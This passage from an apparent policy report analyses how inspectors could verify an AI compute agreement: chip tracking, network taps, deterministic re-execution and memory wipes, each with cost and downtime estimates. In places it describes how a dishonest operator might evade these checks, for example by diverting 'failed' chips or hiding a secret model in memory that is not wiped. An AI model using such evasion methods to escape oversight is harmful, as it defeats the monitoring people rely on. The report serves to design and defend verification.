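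Repairs change the list much more slowly. At 450 replacements a year, it would take more than two years for 1% of the entries to become wrong. But repairs happen at unpredictable times and give an operator an excuse to remove chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) explains that proving a chip defective can take experts months, so companies usually replace suspect chips without a full diagnosis. Some chips removed as faulty may still work, and an operator could move a few hundred a year to a hidden site without reporting an unusual number of failures.

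Retired chips are a bigger risk because there are more of them, and an old accelerator can still contribute to a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that governments could buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction. Baker would have inspectors watch the destruction or make owners store old chips until they were obsolete, neither of which would interrupt a working machine.

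Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Otherwise, an operator who couldn't show inspectors a chip could claim to have shipped it elsewhere the day before.

### Checking chips before anyone depends on them

Inspectors don't have to start their list again each time chips are replaced. They can add each chip that arrives and remove each one that leaves, as long as they know about both. Without these updates, the list could be out of date before they had finished checking it.

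New chips are easier to track when they arrive because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. They expect this to work today, since TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Replacement can also help inspectors by removing chips with weak built-in security. Baker and colleagues warn that such chips may have to be replaced before inspectors can rely on their data, and operators will eventually replace many of them anyway.

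New machines also go through testing before anyone uses them. ASUS tests each server and then the complete rack before shipping it, switching the power on and off repeatedly and running the equipment under heavy load, which engineers call burn-in. If a test fails, engineers must find and fix the fault before the rack can move to the next stage. Inspectors could query the chips during these tests, or look inside a tray while it is open for other work.

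The factory would also be a convenient place to record fingerprints. Tee and Happel's method needs a new random number, or seed, for every later check, so that an operator can't replay an old answer. They recorded eight runs per seed, which takes about 23 seconds. Recording enough for monthly checks over five years would take about 23 minutes per chip, and the factory could record many chips at once.

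There may be less time to check chips after delivery. ASUS says it can deploy a rack of the previous generation in about 30 minutes, but that figure is for automated software setup. Commissioning a whole cluster also includes installing the racks, connecting the coolant and testing the network. ASUS doesn't say how long its burn-in tests take.

A delay that keeps 100,000 accelerators waiting would cost $952,000 an hour, or about $23 million a day, at $9.52 an hour each. The newest chips would probably cost more per hour. The total depends heavily on when inspectors work.

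Suppose the racks arrive over 30 days and the operator can't start training until the last one is ready. Five inspectors have to check 300 chips:

| When inspectors work | Delay at 10 minutes per chip | Delay at an hour per chip |
|---|---|---|
| After all the racks have arrived | 10 hours ($9.5 million) | 60 hours ($57 million) |
| As the racks arrive, 10 chips a day | 20 minutes ($320,000) | 2 hours ($1.9 million) |

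In the second row, only the last day's 10 chips cause any delay. The 10-minute figure is probably too low for a chip in a liquid-cooled tray, and the hour is a more cautious guess. The advantage would also shrink if the operator wanted to use each rack as soon as it arrived, because holding every rack for a day would cost the same $23 million as holding the finished cluster for a day.

Inspectors would still need cameras and occasional samples from running machines, in case someone altered or removed a chip later. But those samples could be smaller or less frequent if inspectors already knew what had entered the building.

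Spare parts should go through the same checks when they reach the storeroom. A technician could then install one as soon as a machine failed and report the serial numbers of the old and new parts later. If inspectors had to approve each replacement on the spot, a training run that crashed overnight might have to wait for an inspector to arrive.

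## Installing network taps in a working data center

A genuine, declared chip can still run a forbidden job. Many proposals therefore call for network taps on a data center's cables to find out what the chips are doing. Technicians would have to interrupt each connection once to install a tap. The tap would then stay on the network for years and could slow traffic or fail.

The most detailed study of the costs is *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026, last updated in April) by Naci Cankaya, who works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the paper's design, a tap records the time and a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The inspectorate receives the hashes but not the data. The operator keeps the data and must produce the matching data in a secure facility if the inspectorate later asks about a particular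 hash.

### Splitting light or forwarding data

Most connections longer than a few meters carry data as light through glass fiber. A passive tap is a splitter that sends most of the light on to its destination and the rest to a recording device. It adds no electronics to the live connection, so it doesn't delay the data, and traffic keeps flowing if the recorder fails.

The splitter does weaken the signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels:

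loss = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that continues)

A tap that lets 90% of the light continue causes a loss of 0.46 decibels, and one that lets 95% continue causes a loss of 0.22. Splices and small imperfections add up to 0.3 decibels more. That is similar to the 0.35 decibel loss of an ordinary connector, but fast links can tolerate little extra loss. A link stops working when its total loss is too high.

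An active tap receives the data and resends it, so it can tidy up the timing and format of the traffic. This makes the record more trustworthy, but the traffic then depends on the tap working.

### Three places for taps

All traffic in or out of the building crosses a few fibers. Cankaya estimated this traffic for a unit of 256 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in 32 servers. Serving a language model at full load, the unit would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once the software has packaged it for sending, so the total is 0.77 gigabits per second, while a cheap network card can handle ten.

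A building with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. To allow for 100 times more traffic, Cankaya included 300 transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back, and 150 programmable chips to compute the hashes. These would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion Epoch AI estimated xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost.

Cankaya would use active taps here and have them delay the data slightly to obscure its timing. The delay would be small compared with the 10 to 100 milliseconds a model takes to produce each token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device that should add as little delay as possible. Users would probably not notice the difference between the two designs.

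The storage network carries training data and checkpoints between the accelerators and the disks. Its traffic comes in bursts. In a file system built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, traffic peaked at about 40 gigabytes per second but averaged about 3. Cankaya would therefore use passive taps that share recording equipment able to handle about 12% of the links' full capacity. The operator would then have to avoid running all the storage links at full speed at once.

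Cankaya considers this restriction minor, but it could matter more during restarts, when every machine loads a checkpoint at once. Filling the 20 terabytes of memory in a unit of H100s would take 55 seconds at the restricted rate, compared with about 6 at full speed. At Meta's measured failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would restart about 29 times a day, losing an extra 24 minutes, or 1.6% of the day. The real loss should be much smaller, because a checkpoint doesn't fill all the memory and the disks may not be able to supply data at full speed anyway.

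The network between accelerators carries far too much data to record in full, since each unit could exchange about 205 terabits per second with other units. Cankaya would put a passive splitter on every link and connect the splitters to an optical switch, which would send the traffic from one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per unit. Taps deeper inside a unit would cost more, mainly because many of the existing transceivers are unsuitable.

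| Place | Kind of tap | Parts as a share of the data center's cost | Parts for 100,000 accelerators | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside links | Active | About 0.01% | $0.5 million | Small compared with the time per token |
| Storage network | Passive | 0.3–0.5% | $14–23 million | None from the splitters |
| Network between accelerators | Passive, sampled | 0.2–1.5% | $9–70 million | None from the splitters |

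The dollar figures assume $12 million per unit, which Cankaya derived from the cost of Colossus 1. An appendix to the study gives a higher estimate for storage, 0.6% to 0.75%, but the parts it lists add up to $35,000 to $60,000 per unit, which matches the lower range in the table. Replacing unsuitable transceivers would add about $40,000 and bring the total to 0.6% to 0.8%.

### What installation would involve

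Technicians would install passive taps one link at a time. They would stop using the link, disconnect it, and splice a splitter into the fiber, or perhaps swap the cable for one with a splitter already in it. Before returning the link to service, they would have to check that enough light still reached the far end.

Links that use multimode fiber need more work. Many short connections use this fiber, which is wide enough for light to take several paths and works with cheaper transceivers. Cankaya doesn't expect passive taps to work on it, partly because no suitable amplifier exists for the weak signal that reaches the recorder. Technicians would have to replace the fiber and transceivers with single-mode versions, which carry light along one path. The transceivers plug in, so technicians wouldn't have to rebuild the servers. Replacing the transceivers throughout the accelerator network would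 cost about 1% of the data center's cost, compared with 0.1% if the operator had originally ordered the right kind.

The outside links should be the easiest to tap without downtime, because there are few of them and an operator with spare capacity could move traffic off one fiber while technicians worked on it. CoreWeave planned to install its power meters in a similar way.

The links between accelerators would be much harder to tap. Cankaya's design needs 256 splitters per unit for these links and another 64 for storage. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 391 such units, so it would need about 125,000 splitters.

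Cankaya priced the parts but not the downtime. The figures below are an illustration based on these assumptions:

- The cluster is being used for synchronous training.
- A crew takes one day to tap and test a unit, which is out of use meanwhile.
- Each time spare units replace the ones due for work, the whole run pauses for 15 minutes, as in the earlier example of a 96-hour visit.
- An idle accelerator costs $9.52 an hour.

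| How the crews work | Training time lost | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units a day, with spares in their place | 10 hours | 3.4 million | $32 million |
| One unit a day, with a spare in its place | 98 hours | 12.2 million | $116 million |
| Ten units a day, with the whole cluster off | 40 days | 96 million | $914 million |

Working on one unit at a time would lose more than three times as much computing time as working on ten, because every swap pauses the entire run. It would also take more than a year. Working on ten at a time requires 2,560 spare accelerators, about ten times as many as in the earlier example. An operator without that many spares could use Meta's replica design instead.

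The one-day figure is a guess. If each unit took two days, the loss from idle units would double, although the number of pauses would stay the same. The rental price is for newer chips than the H100s in Cankaya's study, so the cost estimates may be too high. Even so, the downtime could easily cost as much as the taps. The operator could avoid most of the downtime by installing the taps between training runs or before a new cluster opens, when technicians are testing the cables anyway.

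For a worldwide agreement, Cankaya suggests tapping the outside links first and adding storage taps over the following months or year. Taps between accelerators would take several years because some parts are scarce. Covering the world's projected stock of AI chips would take about 390,000 optical switches, but an industry forecast put production at just over 50,000 in 2029, though newer forecasts are higher. Accelerators would keep running during the wait unless the agreement required operators to switch off clusters without taps.

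### When a tap fails

Installation happens once, but a tap can fail at any time. Cankaya gives the example of a 256-GPU unit whose only outside connection runs through an active tap. The unit produces 50 billion tokens a day, which sell for $2 per million:

50,000 million tokens × $2 per million = $100,000 a day

If the tap fails, the unit can't reach its customers and loses about $4,200 in revenue every hour. That figure is somewhat high, since the study elsewhere uses a rate of 385,000 tokens a second, which comes to 33 billion tokens and about $67,000 a day, or about $2,800 an hour. A failure that cut off the whole building would be far more expensive. A training run might continue, because the accelerators exchange gradients inside the building, but engineers would lose their remote connection.

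Cankaya expects the taps to be at least as reliable as the rest of the network, which uses more complicated equipment, and suggests adding backup hardware. That seems affordable, since installing two of everything on the outside links would still cost only about 0.02% as much as the data center. But taps of the same design could share a defect and all fail together, in which case the backups wouldn't help.

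A passive tap uses a splitter, which cannot crash, but the light it diverts could leave a weak link with too little to work. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers showing that the strength of the light reaching transceivers varies widely. Lasers also weaken over several years. Cankaya concludes that a loss of even 0.5 decibels would measurably increase failures across a large network, and so prefers splitters that let 95% of the light through.

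Switches and cables caused 35 of the unexpected stops in Llama 3's training. If taps had increased that number by 10%, the extra three or four stops would have delayed training by about an hour in total. The 10% is an assumption, and a careless installation could cause a larger increase.

### Copper cables inside racks

Inside newer racks such as NVIDIA's NVL72, accelerators exchange data through copper cables, which are cheaper than fiber for up to 3 to 5 meters. A splitter can't divide such fast electrical signals, so a tap has to read the signal, turn it into digital data and send out a new copy.

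Cankaya considers two ways to tap a rack's network traffic. The manufacturer of the rack's network switches could change the switch chips to copy a sample of the traffic to a separate output. This would add no delay, but only the manufacturer can make the change. The other way is to use a retimer, a small device that cleans up and repeats a signal partway along a cable. Retimers already exist, but their makers would have to add an output for the copied data.

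Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each time the signal passes through, and Cankaya expects a longer delay at the newest speeds. Light covers about 12 meters of fiber in 60 nanoseconds, so the retimer would add more delay than the short cable. Over a long training run, these delays could add up to a lasting slowdown, but nobody seems to have measured how large it would be.

Either approach would take at least a year to reach manufacturing. By then, operators might already be installing the next generation of racks. The manufacturer could avoid this by including the outlet in the next rack from the start. For existing racks, Cankaya would rely more on taps in the storage network and on the outside links.

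### Repeating past computations

A hash proves that data passed through the network, but not that it came from the declared computation. The inspectorate could check whether it did by re-executing a random sample while the original cluster keeps running.

The inspectorate could repeat only a small sample of the cluster's computations. If it repeated one in every 1,000, it would need computing power equal to 0.1% of the cluster's, or 1% if its machines were ten times less efficient. Even so, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects the checks to cover millions of computations a day and therefore to be automatic.

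The operator also has to store the data until the inspectorate can no longer ask for it. By Cankaya's figures, the outside traffic of 100,000 GPUs at full load would be about 3.2 petabytes a day. Most of that is repetitive packaging around the tokens and should compress well.

The software changes needed for re-execution may be a bigger burden than the hardware changes. The repeated result has to match the original exactly, because even the smallest difference produces a different hash. AI software often gives slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

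Services usually process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in whichever order is fastest for that batch size. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the service is. Batch-invariant software fixes this by using the same order for every batch size, which rules out some of the fastest methods.

Making inference deterministic used to slow it down a lot. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, compared with 61.5% for the first version of deterministic inference from the AI company Thinking Machines.

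Newer figures are much lower. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a post from May 2026, puts the overhead at less than 5% for the company's whole system. For a while, its batch-invariant software was faster than the ordinary kind because it also had faster communication between chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on its model, describes the overhead as "minimal" but gives no percentage. It also says that in most cases DeepSeek gave up a technique for speeding up small batches, which may slow some work. *Detent* (2026), a newer system that makes existing serving software batch-invariant, claims "near-stock speed" in its title.

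Even a 5% loss over a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators would waste 10.8 million accelerator-hours, more than the 9.9 million lost if inspectors froze the whole cluster for 96 hours. But Thinking Machines and DeepSeek adopted repeatable software for their own reasons. Thinking Machines finds that it makes training more stable and faults easier to locate. An agreement that required it would add little or no overhead for these firms, but a firm whose software wasn't repeatable could lose much more than 5% at first.

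Switching could also take engineers a lot of time. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its chips, explains that the general settings for repeatable training don't apply to some of DeepSeek-V4's own code. In AMD's test, two parts of that code still produced different results between runs. An operator would have to find and fix every such part before the inspectorate could rely on exact matches.

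Cankaya suggests two ways around the problem for data exchanged between accelerators. The taps could store the small samples themselves, so that the operator wouldn't have to recreate them perfectly. Alternatively, the operator could record conditions such as the batch size and reproduce them later. The second approach might avoid slowing the original work, but Cankaya considers it more speculative.

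### Targets and estimates

Cankaya's feasibility study sets a target of less than 5% of the cost of the monitored equipment for taps, and ideally less than 1%. The system overview allows up to 10% for a complete verification system, ideally less than 1%, and sets a target of installing it in weeks or months. These targets are based partly on what Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept.

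Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts. The group estimates that the verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, and that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

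Cankaya's cost shares for all three places add up to about 0.5% to 2%. The lower part of that range fits the AI Futures Project's estimate, but a data center with taps deep inside its accelerator network would exceed it. The estimate is also for new data centers, where technicians can install everything before the machines start work. In the example above, tapping ten units at a time in a working cluster cost $32 million in downtime, another 0.7% of what the cluster cost to build.

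None of these percentages includes any slowdown from making software repeatable. A 5% slowdown on a $4.7 billion cluster is like losing the use of about $235 million of equipment for as long as the slowdown lasts. Such a slowdown could therefore matter more to an operator than the price of the taps.

### Tests so far

Taps already work in some demanding networks. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of them to record trading data, and similar devices handle up to 400 gigabits per second with negligible delay. Taps may still disrupt AI training, where tens of thousands of accelerators wait for one another.

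Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, mention two prototype network taps for AI, one by Ulyssean and one by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes laboratory tests of the hashing step. One server with a 32-core processor could keep up with a 400-gigabit-per-second link if packets were about 1,500 bytes or larger, but not if they were very small. A more compact network processor from NVIDIA reached only 162 gigabits per second.

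The traffic in these tests came from another server instead of a working AI cluster. The approach would also need roughly one server per link, or 256 extra servers for the links between accelerators in a 32-server unit. Cankaya's optical switch would avoid this by letting many links share one recorder. If a recorder behind a passive tap can't keep up, the inspectorate loses part of its record but the cluster doesn't slow down.

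Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a less intrusive method on two servers with two GPUs each. A small program read the servers' own traffic counters every 15 seconds, so nobody had to touch a cable. It recorded how much data the servers exchanged, but not the contents. The volume of traffic can help distinguish training from serving users, but checking the work by re-execution requires the contents.

There appears to be no published pilot of network taps in a production AI cluster as of early December 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) offers a schematic design, and Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop for verification researchers, writes that technical demonstrations are still at a very early stage. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, Amodo Design's own progress report lists six of the approach's 17 engineering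 tasks as not started and seven as not on track. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that the AI Futures Project concedes that many essential systems don't exist yet.

No one has measured the downtime from installing taps. Cankaya recommends a small pilot on machines that serve users, using parts already on the market. The pilot could show how long a crew needs to tap each link and how often tapped links fail. Its results would apply less to a synchronous training run, where one badly spliced fiber can stop every machine.

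## Wiping memory to prove what a machine holds

Network taps record data that moves between machines, but not data that stays on one machine. An operator could keep an undeclared model on a server that officially answers users' questions, and train the model a little whenever the server had spare capacity. Inspectors might not notice if the server sent out only a small amount of extra data.

A memory wipe would delete such a model. The operator overwrites everything the machine holds, inspectors confirm the overwrite, and the operator then loads only software and models that the inspectorate has approved. The machine does no useful work during this process.

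How often inspectors would want a wipe depends on how fast data can leave the machines. Suppose an agreement limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, which should be enough for serving text. A trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so sending out a full update of its parameters would take about 28 hours. A daily wipe would destroy any secret training progress on the rack before all of it could get out. But operators can compress such updates, so even a daily wipe might not be frequent enough.

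### How a wipe works

The operator fills the machine's memory with values that inspectors can check. If the right values occupy every location, there is no room for anything else. Inspectors can't rely on a report of what is in memory, because the operator controls the software that would produce it.

The first software method for doing this dates from 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). Most early versions required inspectors to cut the device off from all outside help, since another computer could otherwise compute the answers for it. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) replaced that requirement with a time limit, so another computer may be connected if it is too far away to answer in time. They intended the method for cheap internet-connected devices, which may carry malware.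 In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports that Amodo Design, the engineering firm that has also tested network taps, tried the method on AI hardware in 2026.

A wipe has five steps:

1. The operator restarts the machine with a minimal operating system, which leaves almost all the memory free.
2. The inspectorate sends a short random number, called a seed.
3. The machine computes a long series of values from the seed and writes one into each memory location.
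4. The inspectorate asks for the values at randomly chosen locations, and the machine has to return each one within a time limit.
5. The inspectorate compares the answers with its own calculations.

The seed is tiny, so a dishonest operator might keep it, fill the memory with secret data and recompute each value when inspectors asked for it. To prevent this, every value depends on earlier ones:

value(n) = H(n, value(p₁), …, value(pₖ))

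H is a hash function, n is the position in the series, and p₁ to pₖ are earlier positions. Recovering a missing value means recomputing the values it depends on, then the values those depend on, and so on. The wipe is secure if

hashes a cheater can compute within the time limit < hashes needed to recover a missing value

Amodo's server processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond that the engineers assumed as a time limit. They arranged the series so that recovering a value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

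Values near the start of the series are easy to recompute, so the machine has to discard them and store only the hard ones. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory with 4.4 billion hard values would have required the processor to compute 9.1 trillion values in total, which would have taken 61 hours. The engineers cut this time by dividing the memory into sections, each with its own shorter series.

The first version of Amodo's post left out part of the rule about storing only hard values, so its wipe times were wrong. The figures below are the company's corrected ones.

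Checking the answers should be quick. About 3,000 requests, by the same formula that gives the number of chips to sample, have a 95% chance of exposing an operator who has kept 0.1% of the memory for something else. At one millisecond each, they would take three seconds. The inspectorate needs longer to work out the correct answers, but it can do that while the machine is filling its memory. It might want to make more requests, since 0.1% of 15 terabytes is 15 gigabytes, which is enough to hold a small language model.

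### What Amodo Design measured

The engineers began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, with 2 gigabytes of memory and a disk attached. They wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the memory and all of the disk. The hardest part was knowing which memory to leave alone, because the computer crashed if the program overwrote something the operating system needed. A crash during a real inspection could look like cheating, and inspectors would probably have to restart the wipe.

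They then tested a server with a 32-core AMD processor and NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and separately filled a 1-terabyte disk. Their two best-known figures are extrapolations from these smaller tests to NVIDIA's GB200, the kind of system that AI companies install by the rack.

| Equipment | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Over 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory wiped, plus a disk | Measured |
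| 1 TB disk | About 95 minutes to fill | Measured |
| GB200 tray without its disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
| GB200 system with 15 TB of storage | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB disk |

The GB200 has a different processor from the AMD one in the test, so the 43-minute estimate could be wrong in either direction.

Nobody appears to have published results from a full wipe of a GB200 since then. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. It times a GPU as it hashes data, to find out whether the data is in the GPU's own memory or has to come from elsewhere. The test doesn't empty the memory, and they present its results as indications rather than proof.

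### Why disks take so long

The 1-terabyte disk had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, which would have filled it in about four minutes. It kept to that speed for roughly the first 12 gibibytes, then slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes per second. The average over the whole disk was 160 mebibytes per second, about 4% of the advertised speed.

Disks like this one have a small, fast section for recent files, typically about 30 gigabytes on a 1-terabyte drive. Everyday use rarely exceeds that capacity, but a wipe does because it has to fill the entire disk.

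The 24-hour estimate is about 95 minutes multiplied by 15. It pessimistically assumes that the disks in a GB200 would slow down as much as the one Amodo tested, and that the machine would write to only one disk at a time. If the disks could sustain 4,000 megabytes per second, writing 15 terabytes would take about an hour. samdorey expects newer disks to hold their speed better, but still thinks the volume of storage will be the main constraint.

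### Why everything has to be wiped at once

If inspectors wiped disks one at a time, the operator could move secret data onto a disk that was already wiped. The operator could also do this between trays, or between any two machines that can exchange data.

The time limit doesn't fully solve this problem inside a data center, where the helper may be in the next rack. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server's memory takes one to two microseconds. At that speed, a machine could do it hundreds of times within the millisecond Amodo assumed. Inspectors could set a much shorter limit, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. If it can't, inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from one another or fill all their memory at the same time.

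Some memory would remain unwiped even then. Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches. The operating system and drivers also need some space, though the engineers think they can keep this below one gibibyte. Flash disks are a bigger worry because they contain spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and Cankaya lists what an operator could hide there as an open question.

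### How much working time a wipe would take

The shares below are an illustrative calculation from Amodo's two estimates. They count only the wipe itself.

| How often | 43-minute wipe | 24-hour wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0.1% of working time | 3.3% |
| Every week | 0.4% | 14% |
| Every day | 3% | All of it |

One 43-minute wipe a month would use up nearly all of the 43.2 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% uptime promise allows.

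In a training run, saving a checkpoint before the wipe and restarting afterwards would add about 15 minutes, on the assumptions used earlier for a 96-hour visit. The shorter wipe, which leaves out the disks, would then take 58 minutes. If all 100,000 accelerators in a cluster were wiped at once, the operator would lose about 97,000 accelerator-hours, worth $920,000 at the B200 rental price. A 24-hour wipe that included the disks would cost $23 million. Twelve weekly wipes over a 90-day run would take less than half a day in total without disks, and 12 days with them.

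For a machine that serves users, NVIDIA's median recovery time of 3.5 minutes suggests a total of about 47 minutes. But those recoveries didn't follow a wipe. After a wipe, the operator would have to reinstall the full operating system, which Amodo didn't time. At the speed Amodo measured, restoring one terabyte to the disks would take another hour and a half, so an operator in a hurry would load the model straight into memory over the network.

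If the machine is training a model, the run's progress also has to survive the wipe. The operator would store the checkpoint elsewhere, and the inspectorate would record its hash to make sure that the same checkpoint went back in. Since an operator could hide undeclared data in the checkpoint, inspectors might also need to re-execute some of the work that produced it.

Operators can fit wipes around serving more easily if they can isolate small groups of machines. In Cankaya's design, a group of a few hundred accelerators can serve a model by itself, with taps on its links to everything else. A 100,000-accelerator cluster would have 391 such groups. If each wipe took 47 minutes, wiping two groups at a time would cover the cluster in less than a week and take only 0.5% of its capacity out of use. If each wipe took 24 hours, covering the cluster in a week would mean wiping 56 groups at a time,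 or 14% of the cluster, which is more spare capacity than most operators keep.

### Making wipes faster

The most promising remedy is to keep disks out of the trays. The machines would load models from separate storage over the network, and a wipe would take about 43 minutes. If the trays held only memory that needs power to retain data, inspectors might even clear them by switching them off, although memory chips can hold their contents briefly after losing power. Inspectors would still need to check the separate storage, perhaps with taps on its links. Existing trays would need changes, and Amodo hasn't yet studied what a data center built this way would look like.

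Writing to several disks in parallel should also reduce the time. If the 15 terabytes were split across four equal disks, the 24 hours would fall to about six, and with eight disks to about three. With enough disks, the machine might be unable to compute values as fast as the disks can write them, and Amodo suggests using the GPUs to produce the values.

Sending random data from outside looks less useful than computing it on the machine. samdorey estimates that a whole rack has 500 terabytes of storage and memory. Sending that much data over an ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, and the disks would still have to write it all.

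Amodo also wants to investigate partial wipes, which would cover only some of the memory each time. These are harder to reconcile with the need to wipe everything at once, because an operator could move secret data out of whichever part was due next. Wiping a seventh of the disks every day would also take as much time in total as wiping them all once a week, unless the machine could keep working during the wipe.

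It might be better to fill the disks once and leave the values there. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note whose author warns that it may contain major errors, describes a scheme that keeps memory full through repeated checks. If inspectors applied it to disks the operator doesn't need, the 24 hours would be needed only once. Slow disks would then help the inspectors, because an operator who overwrote the values would need many hours to restore them and could fail a surprise check in the meantime.

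### Which agreements would need wipes

An agreement that only limited how many chips a country owned, or only required companies to report their models, would not need memory wipes. A complete shutdown would not need them either, because inspectors can tell from a large data center's power use and cooling that it is off, as *notes on software based compute usage verification* points out.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes memory wipes. They would be most useful under an agreement that let operators serve approved models but banned them from training new ones. The same accelerators can serve and train models, so inspectors would want to know that operators weren't secretly training a model between visits. They would probably need frequent wipes, so whether the method was practical would depend on whether each wipe took 43 minutes or 24 hours.

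Even here, other methods might replace memory wipes. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* aims to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undeclared work out through the tapped wires. If it succeeded, a hidden model would be of little use to its owner, and wipes would mainly guard against leaks by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines. Cankaya treats memory checks as an optional addition to taps, because their equipment has to sit much closer to the memory, which makes it more complex and expensive to install. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check that a data center's work has a property that serving models naturally has and training a frontier model can't have. A much simpler idea, from the research note, is to put the GPUs in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each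 one together.

An agreement might also call for a single wipe, for instance when a cluster switched from permitted training to serving, or when monitoring began. Even a 24-hour wipe would take only 0.3% of a year, and the operator could schedule it for a day when the machines were due to stop anyway.

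## Whether racing firms would refuse inspection over lost time

Even a one-day stop could worry a firm that expects a rival to release a better model next month. By the summer of 2026, many people at American AI companies believed that development might soon have to slow down but that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If they are right, a firm might resist even an inspection that cost it little money, because its competitors would keep working during the stop.

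A firm couldn't simply turn inspectors away. Governments would join the agreement, and national law could compel companies to admit inspectors, just as American officials can seek a warrant when a chemical plant refuses consent. A firm that objected would more likely lobby against the agreement, challenge it in court or drag out each visit.

### Why a few days could matter

Releasing the best model first has commercial value. Some customers will sign contracts and stay after rivals catch up, and investors notice who is ahead. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

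Lost days might also compound. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so a model that finishes late also starts helping late. Suppose two identical firms double their capability every 91 days, and one is behind the other:

share of the rival's capability = 2^(−days behind ÷ 91)

A firm four days behind its rival has 97% of the rival's capability on any given date, and a firm 48 days behind has 69%. The delay doesn't grow over time, so the firm four days behind reaches every milestone four days after its rival. It would fall further behind only if being ahead made the rival faster, for instance because extra sales paid for more chips. That is plausible for a lead of several months but much less so for a lead of four days.

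Uncertainty about rivals is harder to resolve. An American firm can see what inspectors do in its own building, but not how long they spend in a Chinese one or whether a competitor has a cluster hidden from them. It might assume that its rivals lose less time and oppose inspections even if they treat everyone equally.

The leading firm has the strongest reason to object to inspection. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have no incentive to join a monitoring agreement, although the country behind might welcome one. A leading firm could reason the same way. Daley thinks monitoring is more realistic when neither side expects a small lead to last.

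### Relative delay

What matters in a race is how much more time a firm loses than its rival:

relative delay = days the firm loses − days its rival loses

Suppose firm A expects to release a model on March 1 and firm B on March 11. If inspectors stop both for four days, the dates become March 5 and March 15. A is still ten days ahead, so it has no relative delay. If inspectors stop only A, its lead shrinks to six days. If they stopped only A 12 times before the release, for four days each time, A would lose 48 days and release its model 38 days after B.

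Equal delays would therefore leave the firms in the same order, but equal visits may not cause equal delays. Inspectors might reach A in the middle of a training run and B between runs. A four-day visit to each firm would then delay only A's model. Monitoring that slowed every cluster by 5% could also delay firms unequally, because a 90-day run would lose the equivalent of 4.5 days and a nine-month run about 13.5.

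An inspectorate could even out the delays between firms by tracking the training time each one loses, rather than the number of visits. If firm A lost more time than firm B in one quarter, inspectors could schedule A's next visit during a planned stop in training. Publishing the totals would also reassure firms that suspected their rivals were losing less time, although it wouldn't settle suspicions about hidden clusters.

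How much a relative delay matters depends on how close the firms are. The table below assumes the worst case, in which inspectors freeze the leader's whole cluster for four days at each inspection and never inspect its rival.

| Leader's head start | Share lost to one 4-day stop | Share lost to 12 stops in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 29% | All of it, and the leader falls 34 days behind |
| 1 month | 13% | All of it, and the leader falls 18 days behind |
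| 3 months | 4% | 53% |
| 7 months | 2% | 23% |

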